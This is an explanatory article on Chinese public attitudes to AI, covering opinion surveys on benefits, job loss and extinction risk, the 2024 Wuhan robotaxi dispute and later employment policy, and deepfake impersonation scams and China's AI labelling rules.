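# Chinese public opinion and online debate about the risks and benefits of AI

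## What surveys find about Chinese attitudes to AI

In international polls, people in mainland China are among the most likely to say that artificial intelligence (AI) does more good than harm, but about half of the Chinese workers in one of these polls expect it to take their jobs. The government strongly promotes AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI+ plan to spread AI through most of the economy and society by 2030. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution scholar quoted by Semafor, summarized the official message as "AI is great, let's go all in."

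Polls and online debate are the two main sources on what the Chinese public thinks, and each gives an incomplete picture. News outlets need a state licence, and workers may not form unions outside the official federation. Online debate is missing the posts that platforms delete because censors object to them. Polls reach people who never post, but the polling company chooses the questions, and some respondents may wonder who else will see their answers.

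### The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026

The AI Monitor is a yearly online survey by the polling company Ipsos. For the 2026 edition, Ipsos (2026) surveyed people in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April, including about 1,000 in mainland China. Respondents came from online panels, which are pools of internet users who have agreed to answer surveys. In China these panels lean towards urban, educated and better-off people, and Ipsos calls the sample "more connected" than the population. Ipsos gives the accuracy of the Chinese figures as plus or minus 3.5 points. The 2025 column below comes from the previous edition, which covered 30 countries and which Ipsos (2025) published in June 2025.

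| Share of respondents in mainland China who say that | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 83% | 85% |
| AI products and services make them excited | 80% | 83% |
| AI products and services make them nervous | 34% | 40% |
| AI is likely to replace their current job within five years | 43% | 52% |
| AI will improve the job market | 44% | 55% |

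Every row rose, both the hopeful ones and the fearful ones, but chance could account for some of the increases. If two samples each have a margin of error of 3.5 points, the margin on the difference between them is the square root of 3.5² + 3.5², or about 5 points (assuming the 2025 sample was about as large as the 2026 one). The 2-point rise on benefits and the 3-point rise on excitement are within that margin and may be noise. The 6-point rise in nervousness is just outside it. Two increases are well outside it, one fearful and one hopeful: the share of people who expect AI to take their job rose 9 points, and the share who expect a better job market rose 11.

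At least 23% of respondents must have said they were both excited and nervous, since the 83% who were excited and the 40% who were nervous add up to 123%. A year earlier, the same calculation gave a minimum of 14%.

Americans were much less likely than Chinese respondents to express either hope or fear about AI. In the 2026 survey, 38% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks, and 25% thought AI likely to replace their job within five years. The Chinese shares were more than twice as high on both questions. The share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks has also risen outside China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks this question across the Ipsos editions of 2022 to 2025 and shows a gain of 9 points in China, 10 in France and 12 in Germany.

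Over half of workers expect to be replaced, and over half of respondents expect the job market to improve. These findings are compatible because the question about replacement concerns a person's *current* job, and someone can expect to lose it and find another. Ipsos also found that 77% in China expect that more use of AI will improve the economy, and that people there are more hopeful about AI's effect on their own jobs than about its effect on the labour market at large. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026), an April 2026 survey of Chinese chatbot users, similarly found that most were anxious about their jobs and also hoped that AI would open up new income.

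In an Ipsos survey, 79% of respondents in China said they use AI tools without always trusting them, the highest share in any Asia-Pacific market surveyed. Fifty-two percent said they do not check the tools' work, and 86% want companies to disclose when they have used AI.

### Other polls and other wordings

Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) found that 87% of people in China trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The public relations company surveyed 1,000 people online in mainland China in October 2025, with quotas for age, gender and region. It counted the top four points on a nine-point scale as trust, so the 87% includes people who chose six, just above the midpoint. Chinese respondents looked less favourable on another question in the same survey, which asked how they felt about the growing use of AI and offered five answers from "resistant"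 to "passionate". Only 54% chose one of the top two answers, enthusiastic or passionate, and 10% chose one of the bottom two. They were still far more favourable than US respondents, of whom 17% chose one of the top two and 49% one of the bottom two.

A second difficulty with the Edelman figures is that Chinese respondents gave high ratings to nearly everything. When Edelman asked whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI, 87% said they trusted AI researchers, 84% online influencers and 83% chief executives. Of Americans given the same list, 71% trusted friends and family and 27% trusted influencers. The similar Chinese ratings may reflect real trust in all three groups, or just a habit of choosing the upper end of a rating scale. Such a habit would inflate the answers about both hope and fear.

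Questions that make people choose between two opposed statements are less affected by the tendency to agree, because nobody can agree with both. Edelman asked several such questions, and respondents in China were still more optimistic. In China, 71% said that AI will improve most people's working lives rather than harm them, compared with 40% in the United States. This is probably better evidence of Chinese optimism than the widely quoted 87%.

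*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found a lower level of trust, with 68% of Chinese respondents willing to trust AI. Although 67% were concerned about negative outcomes, only 10% believed that the risks outweigh the benefits, so either figure alone would give a misleading impression of how worried respondents were. 51% had experienced or seen a negative outcome, most often an inaccurate answer, and 82% had experienced or seen benefits.

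Polls agree more closely on the share of Chinese people who think AI could replace their jobs than on how that share compares with America's. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that about half of adult internet users in China agree that AI might replace their jobs, close to the 52% in the Ipsos survey. But about half of Americans also agreed, twice the share in the Ipsos survey. The most likely reason is the wording. It is easier to agree that something "might" happen at some point than that it is "likely" within five years, and this difference apparently affected Americans' answers much more. In South Korea and India, two-thirds felt at risk, so on this measure Chinese workers are not especially fearful by Asian standards.

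Two other polls cited in discussions of the subject add little. The text of *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), a video item by the state news agency Xinhua, states that 69% of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but attributes the figure only to "a recent survey". Without a pollster, date or sample, the figure can't be compared with Ipsos's 85%. (The 69% for China in the Melbourne and KPMG study is the share who consider current safeguards sufficient.) The consultancy Public First asked over 18,000 people in 15 countries about Chinese and American AI, but it did not poll in China (Chen, *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, 2026), so its results concern how foreigners see Chinese models.

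All these samples come from people who are online and willing to fill in questionnaires. The people they miss are not necessarily more pessimistic about AI. *Little to Lose*, a study of attitudes to automation among Chinese manufacturing workers, found that local workers worry more than migrant workers about losing their jobs to machines, although labour regulations protect the locals better. Local workers have more secure jobs, so they have more to lose. Factory automation differs from chatbots, but the finding is a reason not to adjust the online polls downwards without evidence.

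### Extinction and loss of control

The polls so far concern products, jobs and everyday risks. The best-documented Chinese survey on existential risk from AI (the possibility that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) is from April 2024 and covers a very unusual group, students at the country's two most prestigious universities. For *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students, about half from Tsinghua University and half from Peking University. They recruited participants through online forums open only to current students and paid each a few yuan.

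Eighty per cent of the students agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% disagreed. Seventeen per cent were worried that machines with AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% were not. They ranked misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Still, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. They were more evenly divided on a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems, which 35% supported and 43% opposed.

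American adults also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. When Corvino and Li asked the students to rank the dangers of AI against each other, rather than compare AI with threats such as nuclear war, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. The students seem to have thought extinction by AI unlikely but still worth worrying about.

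An earlier poll by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, also found much more support for regulating AI than for pausing its development. Corvino and Li report that 27% of respondents supported a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading American model, and under 6% supported a pause on all research into large models. But 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services. Both surveys are now dated because they predate the AI agents that became a craze in China in early 2026, and students at two elite universities do not represent the country as a whole.

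### The "last bus"

Even if the samples were perfect, it would be unclear what respondents mean when they say AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Zilan Qian argued in Asterisk in May 2026 that such answers can reflect a fear of missing out on something inevitable as easily as pleasure in it, and that Chinese people learned this fear in the 1990s.

The argument starts with the reform of state industry. From 1997 the government let weaker state enterprises merge, restructure or fail, and by the end of 1999 over 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. The north-east suffered most. In the Tiexi district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. Workers also lost the housing, medical care, childcare and pensions that their work units had provided. Meanwhile, the Pearl River Delta in the south boomed. Because some people were getting rich so quickly, many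 concluded that those left behind were lazy or unskilled, and officials encouraged them to see the change as a law of history that individuals must adapt to.

The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses this chance will be left out for good. Qian writes that people have since seen that chance in English lessons, then computer science degrees, then the AI crash courses that over 250,000 people paid for in 2023, and most recently OpenClaw, an AI agent that people queued to have installed. Someone in this state of mind would tell a pollster that AI is beneficial and would adopt it early, but would be frightened throughout. Qian grants that some of the enthusiasm is real, especially among people whom the reforms made better off, but argues that the usual survey questions can't measure how much.

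Two results from Edelman's survey bear on the theory. The first seems to count against it. Respondents had to choose whether people like them will gain greatly from generative AI or be left behind. Only 26% in China chose "left behind", the lowest share of the five countries, against 54% in the United States. Even among the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents, the share was 36%. The second result seems to support the theory. Among respondents who trust AI, 85% in China agreed that they feel others are forcing generative AI on them regardless of their own wishes, compared with 48% in the United States.

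Qian would predict such high agreement from people who trust the technology, though a habit of choosing high ratings may have inflated it. The 26% is also less damaging to Qian's view than it first appears, because people hurrying to avoid being left behind usually expect to keep up. But the low figure does count against the stronger claim that Chinese optimism is mostly hidden dread, since a population in dread should not be so confident that people like them will come out ahead.

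The part about the 1990s is harder to test. If people learned the lesson from the layoffs, those in the north-east ought to answer differently from those in the Pearl River Delta. The north-east had just under 8% of China's population in 2016, so a sample of 1,000 that mirrored the country would include about 80 people from there. The margin of error on their answers would be around 11 points, too wide for national polls of this size to settle the question. Age is also a complication. Many of today's young workers were infants during the layoffs or not yet born, and younger respondents reported more anxiety about their occupations in a Tencent Research Institute survey of over 3,000 internet users, which ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* describes. Qian would answer that the mentality spread long ago beyond the region and generation in which it began. That may be so, but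 it also makes the theory compatible with nearly any pattern of answers.

There are simpler explanations for the difference between the two countries. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, starts with young people's different economic outlooks and job prospects. But current prospects in China are not encouraging. PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* puts unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds, excluding students, at roughly triple the overall urban rate of about 5%. If outlook explains the optimism, it is probably because people remember decades of rising living standards, and Qian accepts that this memory matters too.

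### Safe answers

The other suspicion about Chinese polls is that respondents say what the authorities want to hear. Corvino and Li raise it about their own survey. Their students answered anonymously but had to give their ID on WeChat, China's main messaging app, to receive payment. Two questions were political, one on government regulation and one on cooperation with the United States, and a majority gave the answer that matches official policy on each. But Corvino and Li point out that support for regulation is also high in the United States, where one poll put it at 82%.

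The worried answers in these polls suggest that respondents were not merely reciting the official line. The government wants people to adopt AI quickly, yet 52% of workers told Ipsos that it will probably take their job. The students, who gave their WeChat IDs, named surveillance and loss of privacy as the AI risk that concerned them most, in a country whose government runs a vast surveillance system. Soo (2018), in *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*, had already reported on a survey of 8,000 people in which 76% saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy. One of the two organisations behind that survey was the state broadcaster, CCTV. Changes over time are also more reliable than levels. Respondents' caution could explain the 9-point rise between 2025 and 2026 in the share of people who expect to lose their job only if that caution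 fell sharply over the same period.

Still, people in China can voice these fears fairly safely. A complaint about privacy may be aimed at an app, and people can worry about work without accusing anyone. Wanting AI-made content to be labelled doesn't test how frank people are, since labelling is already government policy. People's willingness to admit these fears does not show that they would be equally frank about the state's own use of AI.

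Researchers can use a list experiment to measure how cautiously people answer. They split respondents at random into two groups and show each a list of harmless statements, adding one sensitive statement to the second group's list. People report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates what share of people hold the sensitive view, without any individual having to admit to it. Comparing that estimate with the answers to a direct question shows how much people hold back. Ipsos, Edelman and the student survey relied on direct questions, so their results don't allow this comparison.

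On the most sensitive subjects, the surveys offer no direct Chinese answers to compare. The 2026 Ipsos report gives no Chinese figures for its items on AI in political advertising and in national defence. Edelman did not ask its Chinese respondents whether they trust government leaders or regulators to tell the truth about AI, although it asked both questions in the other four countries.

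## Job loss: the Wuhan robotaxi dispute and what followed

In the summer of 2024, an argument about self-driving taxis in Wuhan made the fear of losing work to AI a trending topic across Chinese social media. The technology company Baidu was rolling out the robotaxis under the name Luobo Kuaipao ("Radish Run", or Apollo Go in English). In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Matt Sheehan reconstructs the dispute and argues that it changed how Chinese officials think about AI and work.

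### The letter and the collision

Ride-hailing apps had been putting Wuhan's taxi trade under pressure for years before robotaxis arrived. In late June 2024, a local taxi company published a letter about its shrinking margins and its drivers' falling incomes. The letter discussed the apps at greater length than robotaxis, but people online argued about the robotaxi section. In that section, the company accused technology firms of "monopolizing resources" and "snatching the rice bowls" (livelihoods) of drivers. It wrote that technology was supposed to make life better, but instead people at the bottom could no longer get enough to eat.

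A couple of weeks later, a Baidu robotaxi hit a pedestrian. Opinion on the accident was split, since the pedestrian had been jaywalking and was not seriously hurt. But the argument about jobs kept growing, and robotaxis "stealing people's rice bowls" became one of the top topics on Chinese social media.

The drivers complained that technology firms were gaining at the expense of people with little to spare. The letter contains a partial answer, because if the apps had done most of the damage by mid-2024, stopping the robotaxis would not have restored anyone's income. Sheehan thinks many officials and ordinary people tacitly accepted a broader argument. China's GDP per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and most people who lost one kind of work in those years ended up better off in another, so perhaps the same would happen with AI. But Sheehan also mentions an exception, the older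 state workers of the north-east, a region that has never really recovered from the reforms of the 1990s.

Sheehan also heard an unconfirmed account that taxi drivers had organised a kind of strike by repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute, which paralysed the service. Sheehan searched online and found no trace of it. The story may have been a rumour or a misunderstanding, or censors may have removed every mention, though Sheehan notes that they are rarely so thorough.

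### Why officials took notice

Several influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan, independently and at different times, that the Wuhan dispute had made officials take job displacement and the public's fear of it seriously. Sheehan admits that this seems out of proportion to a short-lived row on social media. One possible explanation is that the Communist Party pays close attention to collective action over economic grievances, which is partly why Sheehan gives the strike story some credence. Another is that the government learns what people are angry about by censoring online discussion so closely. There is also a precedent, as Sheehan had earlier traced China's first AI regulation partly to a magazine story that went viral.

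This is decent evidence of what policy people believe changed their minds, but weaker evidence of what actually did. They belong to a small community and hear each other's stories, and Sheehan cites no official document that mentions Wuhan.

Sheehan has also twice asked about 12 Chinese AI policy specialists, who inform government regulation and company policy, to rank seven risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. They ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, when it was almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other risks. Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific", warns of selection bias and does not assume that the rankings reflect deeply held beliefs. In a group this small, a few people can move an item several places, and Sheehan does not say whether the same people took part both times. The first round came before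 the Wuhan letter, so the rise is consistent with Sheehan's account, but two years of better AI and poor hiring could explain it equally well.

### A weak labour market

Sheehan writes that after China's Covid lockdowns ended in late 2022, the promised recovery never fully arrived for ordinary wage earners. Young people could not find jobs, and employers cut salaries and stopped promoting staff. This is mostly Sheehan's impression, but the youth unemployment that PBS reported, which works out at around 15%, supports it.

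Office jobs have become scarcer as well. Zhejiang Daily's *人工智能对就业的新一轮冲击调查* (2026), an investigation into AI and employment, cites a labour research institute that monitors recruitment in 300 cities. The institute found that demand for sales, administrative, finance and legal staff was 10% to 30% lower in the first eight months of 2025 than a year earlier. The newspaper links the fall to AI, but weak consumer spending would also reduce companies' need for salespeople and clerks.

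Weak spending also gives companies a reason to automate. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) reviews Chinese economists' writing on AI and jobs and finds that nearly all of them agree AI will hurt employment in the near term. Many fear a vicious circle in which companies with thin profit margins use AI to cut staff, people who lose their jobs or take lower pay spend less, and the further fall in sales adds to the pressure to cut costs.

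### What workers say in 2026

The most detailed recent survey of Chinese attitudes to AI and work comes from Tencent, a technology company that sells AI products, and Fudan University in Shanghai. They surveyed people across the country online in April and July 2026. Quasa's *调查：人们更怕会用AI的人，焦虑相差7.7个百分点* (2026), which draws on a report in Science and Technology Daily, gives a total of 27,115 valid responses, with 6,691 people answering both rounds. Of the people who answered both, 62.0% worried that people who are better at using AI would replace them, and 54.3% were uneasy that AI could do the core tasks of their job.

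Some news reports changed the meaning of the second figure. *AI会不会抢走工作？* (Liu, 2026) describes the 54.3% as people who worry about AI taking their jobs. But *AI进入职场，真正要面对的可能不是机器* (Zhuang, 2026) quotes the question as being about tasks, and a person can be uneasy that AI does those tasks well and still expect to keep the job. The 54.3% is therefore only the survey's closest figure for replacement by AI itself, not a direct measure of it. It happens to be close to the 52% of Chinese workers who told Ipsos that AI would probably take their job within five years.

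Zhuang, who teaches at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing, concludes that anxiety is moving from machines to other people. The 7.7-point gap is too large to be chance in a sample of this size, although "worried" and "uneasy" don't mean quite the same thing. But Zhuang gives no earlier figures for either question, and these would be needed to show that anxiety is moving. Fearing people who know AI better does fit Qian's "last bus" argument that people rush to adopt a technology because they dread being left behind.

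Skilled AI users were more anxious than beginners, but also more confident that they could adapt. They scored 71.3 on the researchers' anxiety index, compared with 60.5 for beginners, and 84.8 on the confidence index, compared with 64.5. Zhuang's explanation for the higher anxiety is that experienced users see more clearly which of their skills are losing value. Another possible explanation is that skilled users work in the occupations that AI affects most.

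Among flexible workers, who lack a regular job with one employer, 75.5% feared a direct effect on their own work, 16.6 points more than among people in regular jobs. Yet about 76% of each group believed they could adapt through training. By the July round, nearly a third of those who had not been learning AI skills in April had started, and over 40% of those who had not considered changing career direction were considering it or already acting. Personal anxiety rose over the same three months, while views of AI's effect on employment as a whole hardly changed.

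Not every survey shows high or rising concern. Wei, a former correspondent for the state broadcaster CCTV, cites a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people in which the share concerned about AI displacing jobs fell from 60.5% to 39.44% in 2025. More, 45.79%, worried that overusing AI would weaken their own abilities. The fall does not necessarily contradict Ipsos, whose job figure rose between 2025 and 2026, but it makes it hard to claim that fear has increased steadily.

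Citi estimates that AI could affect about 31% of jobs in China and that about 9.6% are at risk of displacement. As of April 2026, Citi thought little of this had happened yet, because people were using AI more for themselves than at their employers' direction. The youngest respondents in its survey felt least secure about their jobs, even though they used AI less than others. Citi links this to the exposure of junior roles.

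Individual workers already describe losses. In ABC News' *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, the programmer Fei Zhaojun recalls his boss in Beijing asking whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later, the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues. Fei, 40, now thinks mid-level coders are mostly replaceable and people have to use AI because everyone else does. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, has more work for now because he has been helping to train a translation model, but he says pay in the industry is less than half what it was years ago.

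Neither man calls for stopping AI. Shujing He, an analyst at the advisory firm Plenum, told the Associated Press that she sees far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere, and that people who fear replacement are often eager to start businesses with it. Some of that eagerness may come from necessity. Zhejiang Daily interviewed Wu Weibin, a 39-year-old actor who had appeared in over a hundred short dramas in two and a half years but found no work after February 2026, as AI-made dramas flooded the market. He says he is teaching himself to make AI films because he has no power to resist.

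### Risk assessments and dismissal rulings

The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 was the first major policy document to address these losses, and also the one that promotes AI most strongly. In it, the State Council asked officials to strengthen "employment risk assessments" of AI applications and to steer innovation towards areas that create jobs. Some people told Sheehan that it was contradictory to speed up AI while worrying about its effects.

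Sheehan at first expected nothing to come of the assessments. But a couple of months later, a national standards group finalised guidance on how to assess the effect of generative AI on employment. The guidance was general and voluntary, but it could become stricter, because Chinese regulators often start with vague requirements and tighten them over several years. They did this with labelling requirements for AI-generated content, which first appeared in a 2021 regulation and took full effect only in autumn 2025. Local governments have also begun to respond. The Paper's *政协委员关注人工智能对就业影响，常州：探索建立就业影响评估体系* (2026) reports that Changzhou officials said in a June reply to a local political adviser that the city was exploring its own assessment system.

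Meanwhile, workers were bringing cases under existing labour law. In one that Beijing's human resources bureau publicised, an arbitrator ruled that an employer had violated the Labour Contract Law by dismissing a worker because AI could now do the job. The law lets an employer end a contract after a material change in the "objective circumstances" on which it was based. According to a Xinhua commentary that Sheehan quotes, such a change must be unforeseeable and beyond either side's control. Adopting AI does not meet this test, because the company chooses to do it and so must bear the risk.

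A court in Hangzhou reached a similar result in April 2026, in what Zhejiang Daily describes as the province's first dispute over replacement by AI. The worker, whom the newspaper calls Xiao Zhou, had been a quality supervisor at a finance company's technology subsidiary since November 2022, checking and correcting an AI model's exchanges with users. Two years later the company told him that AI could do the checking alone, demoted him and cut his monthly pay from 25,000 yuan to 15,000. They could not agree, and the company dismissed him in January 2025. The appeal court found the dismissal unlawful and awarded him over 260,000 yuan. Shi Guoqiang, the judge who handled the case, said that using AI to cut costs is a business decision, and that capital and employees should share the gains from technology.

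The award equals a little over ten months of Zhou's old salary. If AI can do his work, the company will recover that money in saved wages within about a year. Rulings like this make replacement slower and more expensive, but do not prevent it. Sheehan suspects that the authorities want this friction because it buys time. Sheehan doubted at first that workers could make much use of the law, until a friend said that such cases are common and that workers often win.

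The rulings help only dismissed employees. A taxi driver who loses passengers to robotaxis has no dismissal to challenge, and neither does a graduate who can't find a job.

### The October 2026 guidelines

On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council published 18-point guidelines on AI and employment. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes them as an attempt to limit displacement in advance rather than respond to layoffs afterwards. The guidelines are administrative instructions to provincial governments and ministries, not a law, and they place firmer demands on officials than on companies.

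The news site Phoenix reprints the text from the government's website, under the headline *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026). The firmest provision covers AI projects in fields where companies need official approval to enter the market. If such a project could cause a large shock to employment, officials must assess the risk to jobs during their review. A robotaxi service looks like an obvious candidate. Officials are also to arrange support for the workers who need new jobs, but the provision does not define a large shock or require them to reject a project that would cause one. For other AI projects, officials are to make assessments "in light of actual conditions", which leaves them a lot of discretion.

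The State Council also tells officials to introduce AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and to be cautious about its scope, intensity and pace in labour-intensive industries. It only encourages companies to try out an "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn affected workers before a large AI rollout and help them move to other work. This part of the guidelines does not require companies to give any warning.

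Farquharson nevertheless considers the call for caution significant, because no policy-making body with this much authority had previously asked so plainly for slower adoption. The guidelines still aim overall to spread AI, telling officials to carry out the AI+ plan in depth and asking universities and vocational schools to expand AI courses at exceptional speed. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that they also include career counselling, full and timely unemployment insurance for those eligible, and action against employers who use algorithms to violate workers' privacy or right to rest.

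### Whether retraining can work

The government argues that AI changes jobs more than it abolishes them, so workers mainly need retraining. In the guidelines, it promises new occupations, such as AI trainer, and courses for graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed. Researchers at ShanghaiTech University supplied evidence for this view in July 2026 with a study of online job adverts from late 2023 to April 2026. They found that about 21 million advertised jobs, 18.6% of the total, had come from recombining tasks, according to Yicai's *AI助力劳动市场，上科大报告称复合型闭环岗位成最大新增量* (2026). In these jobs, one person typically handles a piece of work from the initial request to checking and reporting the result. Chen Qin, the project's chief data scientist, accepts that entry-level jobs are under pressure in the short term but sees no general unemployment crisis in the long run.

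The 21 million figure offers limited reassurance because it counts adverts for recombined jobs but not the old jobs that disappeared to make room for them. If one employee now does work that three people used to share, the advert counts as a new kind of job, even though total employment has fallen by two.

People have also complained on social media about the new jobs for which the state is retraining workers. Farquharson found users describing low pay, repetitive tasks and few chances of promotion in data labelling, which involves tagging the examples that AI models learn from. Some said that employers did not value their training certificates. Local governments subsidise AI video production as another source of work, but the market already has too many AI-made short dramas, and viewers have begun to turn against them. Young people ask online whether these jobs will last or be automated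 too. These complaints don't show how common the problems are.

The economists in Farquharson's review mostly accept that retraining would be useful, but they doubt that there is enough money to do it broadly or that help will arrive in time. One proposal is "skills accounts" funded by the state, employers and employees. Economists have also cautiously discussed a "robot tax" on monopoly profits from AI, which might discourage companies from modernising. One warns that reforming social security could take ten to twenty years, by which time falling prices and weak demand could be entrenched. Even Chen, who is optimistic about the long run, sees pressure on entry-level jobs in the short term.

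The government accepts part of this criticism. The 18 tasks listed in Xinhua's *国务院办公厅印发《关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见》* (2026) include better social insurance for flexible workers and changes to income distribution. Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, quoted by Yicai Global, wants such institutions in place before the effects of AI arrive. But AI is one reason the number of flexible workers is growing, which raises the cost of covering them. Large cash support would also conflict with the views of China's leader, Xi Jinping, who warned in a 2021 speech against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". Sheehan notes that Xi partly objects to governments promising more than they can afford, so he could change his mind, but thinks the rest of his objection is ideological.

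## Deepfake scams and the use of people's faces without consent

Deepfakes are videos, images or sound made with AI to imitate a real person. As in the argument over AI and jobs, people disagree partly about who should pay for the damage. Hardly anyone in China defends people who use deepfakes to cheat others, so the dispute is mostly about who should have stopped the scammers.

### A video call in Fuzhou

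On 20 April 2023 the owner of a technology company in the south-eastern city of Fuzhou took a WeChat video call from someone who looked and sounded like a friend. Sixth Tone gives the date and identifies the owner only as Guo. The caller said he needed to pay a deposit on a bid and wanted to pass the money through Guo's company account. He also sent a fake screenshot of a bank transfer for the sum. Global Times' *Chinese netizens stay alert over AI scam* (2023) reports that Guo lost 4.3 million yuan, about $610,000, within ten minutes.

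According to China Daily's *Police warn of AI fraud after man duped by 'friend'*, police in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, worked with the bank to stop about 3.37 million yuan, or 78% of the money, from reaching the fraudster. Police said they were trying to recover the other 931,600 yuan.

Much of the fraud was old-fashioned. Criminals forged payment receipts long before AI, and Guo said the caller never asked for a loan, only for help moving what seemed to be the caller's own money. The new element was that checking the caller's face and voice, as Guo did, no longer confirmed who was calling.

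Police published Guo's case on a Saturday in May, and by Monday people were discussing it heatedly on Weibo, a social media platform. BusinessLIVE's *‘Deepfake’ scam uncovered in China* (2023), a Reuters report, describes public concern about the use of AI in financial crime. The police urged people to be careful about sharing their biometric data. This advice would not have helped Guo much, because the fraudster had copied a friend's face and voice.

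### Wen Zhengrong meets her copies

The later cases that drew the most attention involved deepfakes of celebrities selling goods. Each buyer loses far less than Guo did, but there can be thousands of buyers, and the celebrity's reputation suffers too.

The actress Wen Zhengrong warned the public about AI copies of herself in April 2025. Early that November, she appeared to be hosting three livestreams at once, in different outfits and with different products, according to *AI deepfakes spur calls for more control* (Jiang, 2025). In City News Service's *Deepfakes Are Turning Celebrity Images into Scams; It's Time to Fight Back*, Wen recalls joining one such stream at 3 or 4 in the morning and asking her double, "If you were Wen Zhengrong, who am I?" The operators immediately blocked her. Her team reported about 50 impersonating accounts in one day. Some disappeared, but others soon came back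 in new forms.

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, said it had removed more than 10,000 videos that faked Wen's face and voice for marketing. In a wider campaign since October, it had acted against 11,000 impersonating accounts and removed over 6,700 products. It said it was also cutting off livestreams, freezing sellers' revenue and suspending businesses. Li Liang, a deputy president of Douyin's parent group, denied that the livestreams impersonating Wen had run on Douyin. That may be true, since the 10,000 removed items were videos, but so many fakes of one actress show that Douyin also had a large problem.

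The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, intervened on 14 November. Jiang (2025), in *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content*, puts the CAC's count of punished impersonating accounts at more than 11,000, and CADE's *China targets AI deepfakes in live-streams* reports that over 8,700 items were removed. Douyin alone had already reported 11,000 accounts, so adding the two account totals would probably count many accounts twice.

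All of these penalties applied to accounts and products. The press does not seem to have reported a fine or an arrest for impersonating Wen, although officials have punished people in similar cases. OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025) describes a 150,000-yuan fine on a company in Quanzhou over fakes of Yu, a well-known retailer. OECD's *Unauthorized Use of AI-Generated Celebrity Likeness in Livestream Sales Leads to Detention* (2026) reports that police in Datong detained a person named Xing for selling goods with a digital copy of the chair of Taiwan's Kuomintang party. AI wrote both summaries, so their details deserve some caution.

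### Wu Yue and the labelled fake

The most prominent case of 2026 began at 3 a.m. on 18 October, when the actress Wu Yue posted an angry message about a WeChat video account called, roughly, "Sister Hua's Skincare Diary". The account had cloned her face and voice to sell a skincare product, and its video ended with an imitation of the Olympic champion Deng Yaping. CCTV reported from screenshots Wu had kept that the livestream had sold 6,732 units in about 30 days and that the product had sold 16,492 in all. It put the sales at over 1.3 million yuan. The 16,492 may include purchases by people who never saw the fake.

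The actor Wu Yue went public about an AI fake of her selling goods because complaining to the platform was too slow. The video came down soon afterwards, and within days the platform permanently banned the account. Wu said she would take legal action. Hebei Radio and Television's *百姓快评 演员吴越自曝遭AI假冒带货 AI造假不能封个号就当交了罚单* (2026) carried a hashtag asking who would catch Sister Hua, now that Sister Hua had caught Wu's face. In its headline, the broadcaster argued that fakers should not be able to treat an account ban like a fine they have paid.

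Wu's case is also a good test of China's labelling rules, because the fake carried a notice that it contained AI-generated content.

### What labels can do

The labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Shanghai's market regulator explains in *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* (2026) that companies offering AI generation services must add a visible label and a hidden one. The hidden label goes in the metadata, information stored with the file that viewers don't normally see. Platforms that spread the content also have duties. The visible notices CCTV found in use were either a declaration by the person posting the video or a warning from the platform that it suspects the video was made with AI.

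The policy fits public opinion, since 86% of Chinese respondents told Ipsos they want companies to disclose AI use. Compliance seems to have improved. CCTV reported in October 2026 that the vast majority of AI videos now had labels, though it gave no percentage. A year earlier, Jiang had found that some merchants covered their labels or put them where few viewers would look. Experts told CCTV that some videos still evade labelling or escape the platforms' detection.

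A hidden label in a video's metadata is lost when someone records the video from a screen, because the recording is a new file. A digital watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture or sound itself. But the rules only encourage watermarks, according to Fan Zhongchen, an economist at Xi'an Jiaotong University who wrote about Wu's case for Yicai. There seems to be no published test of how many Chinese labels survive copying.

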